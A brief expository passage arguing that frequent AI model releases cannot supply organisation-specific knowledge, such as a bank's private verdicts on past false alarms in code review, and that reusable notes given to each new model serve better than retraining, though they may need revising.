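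Frequent model releases make up for missing general skill much better than for missing local knowledge. curl publishes its verdicts, so a later model may train on them. A bank's verdicts on its own software will normally stay private, so a new model will repeat the old false alarms unless someone gives it those verdicts. Notes suit frequent releases because a company can give the same files to each new model, whereas it would have to repeat any training done on the old model's weights. The notes may still need revision, since a warning written for an older model can be unnecessary or harmful for a newer one.
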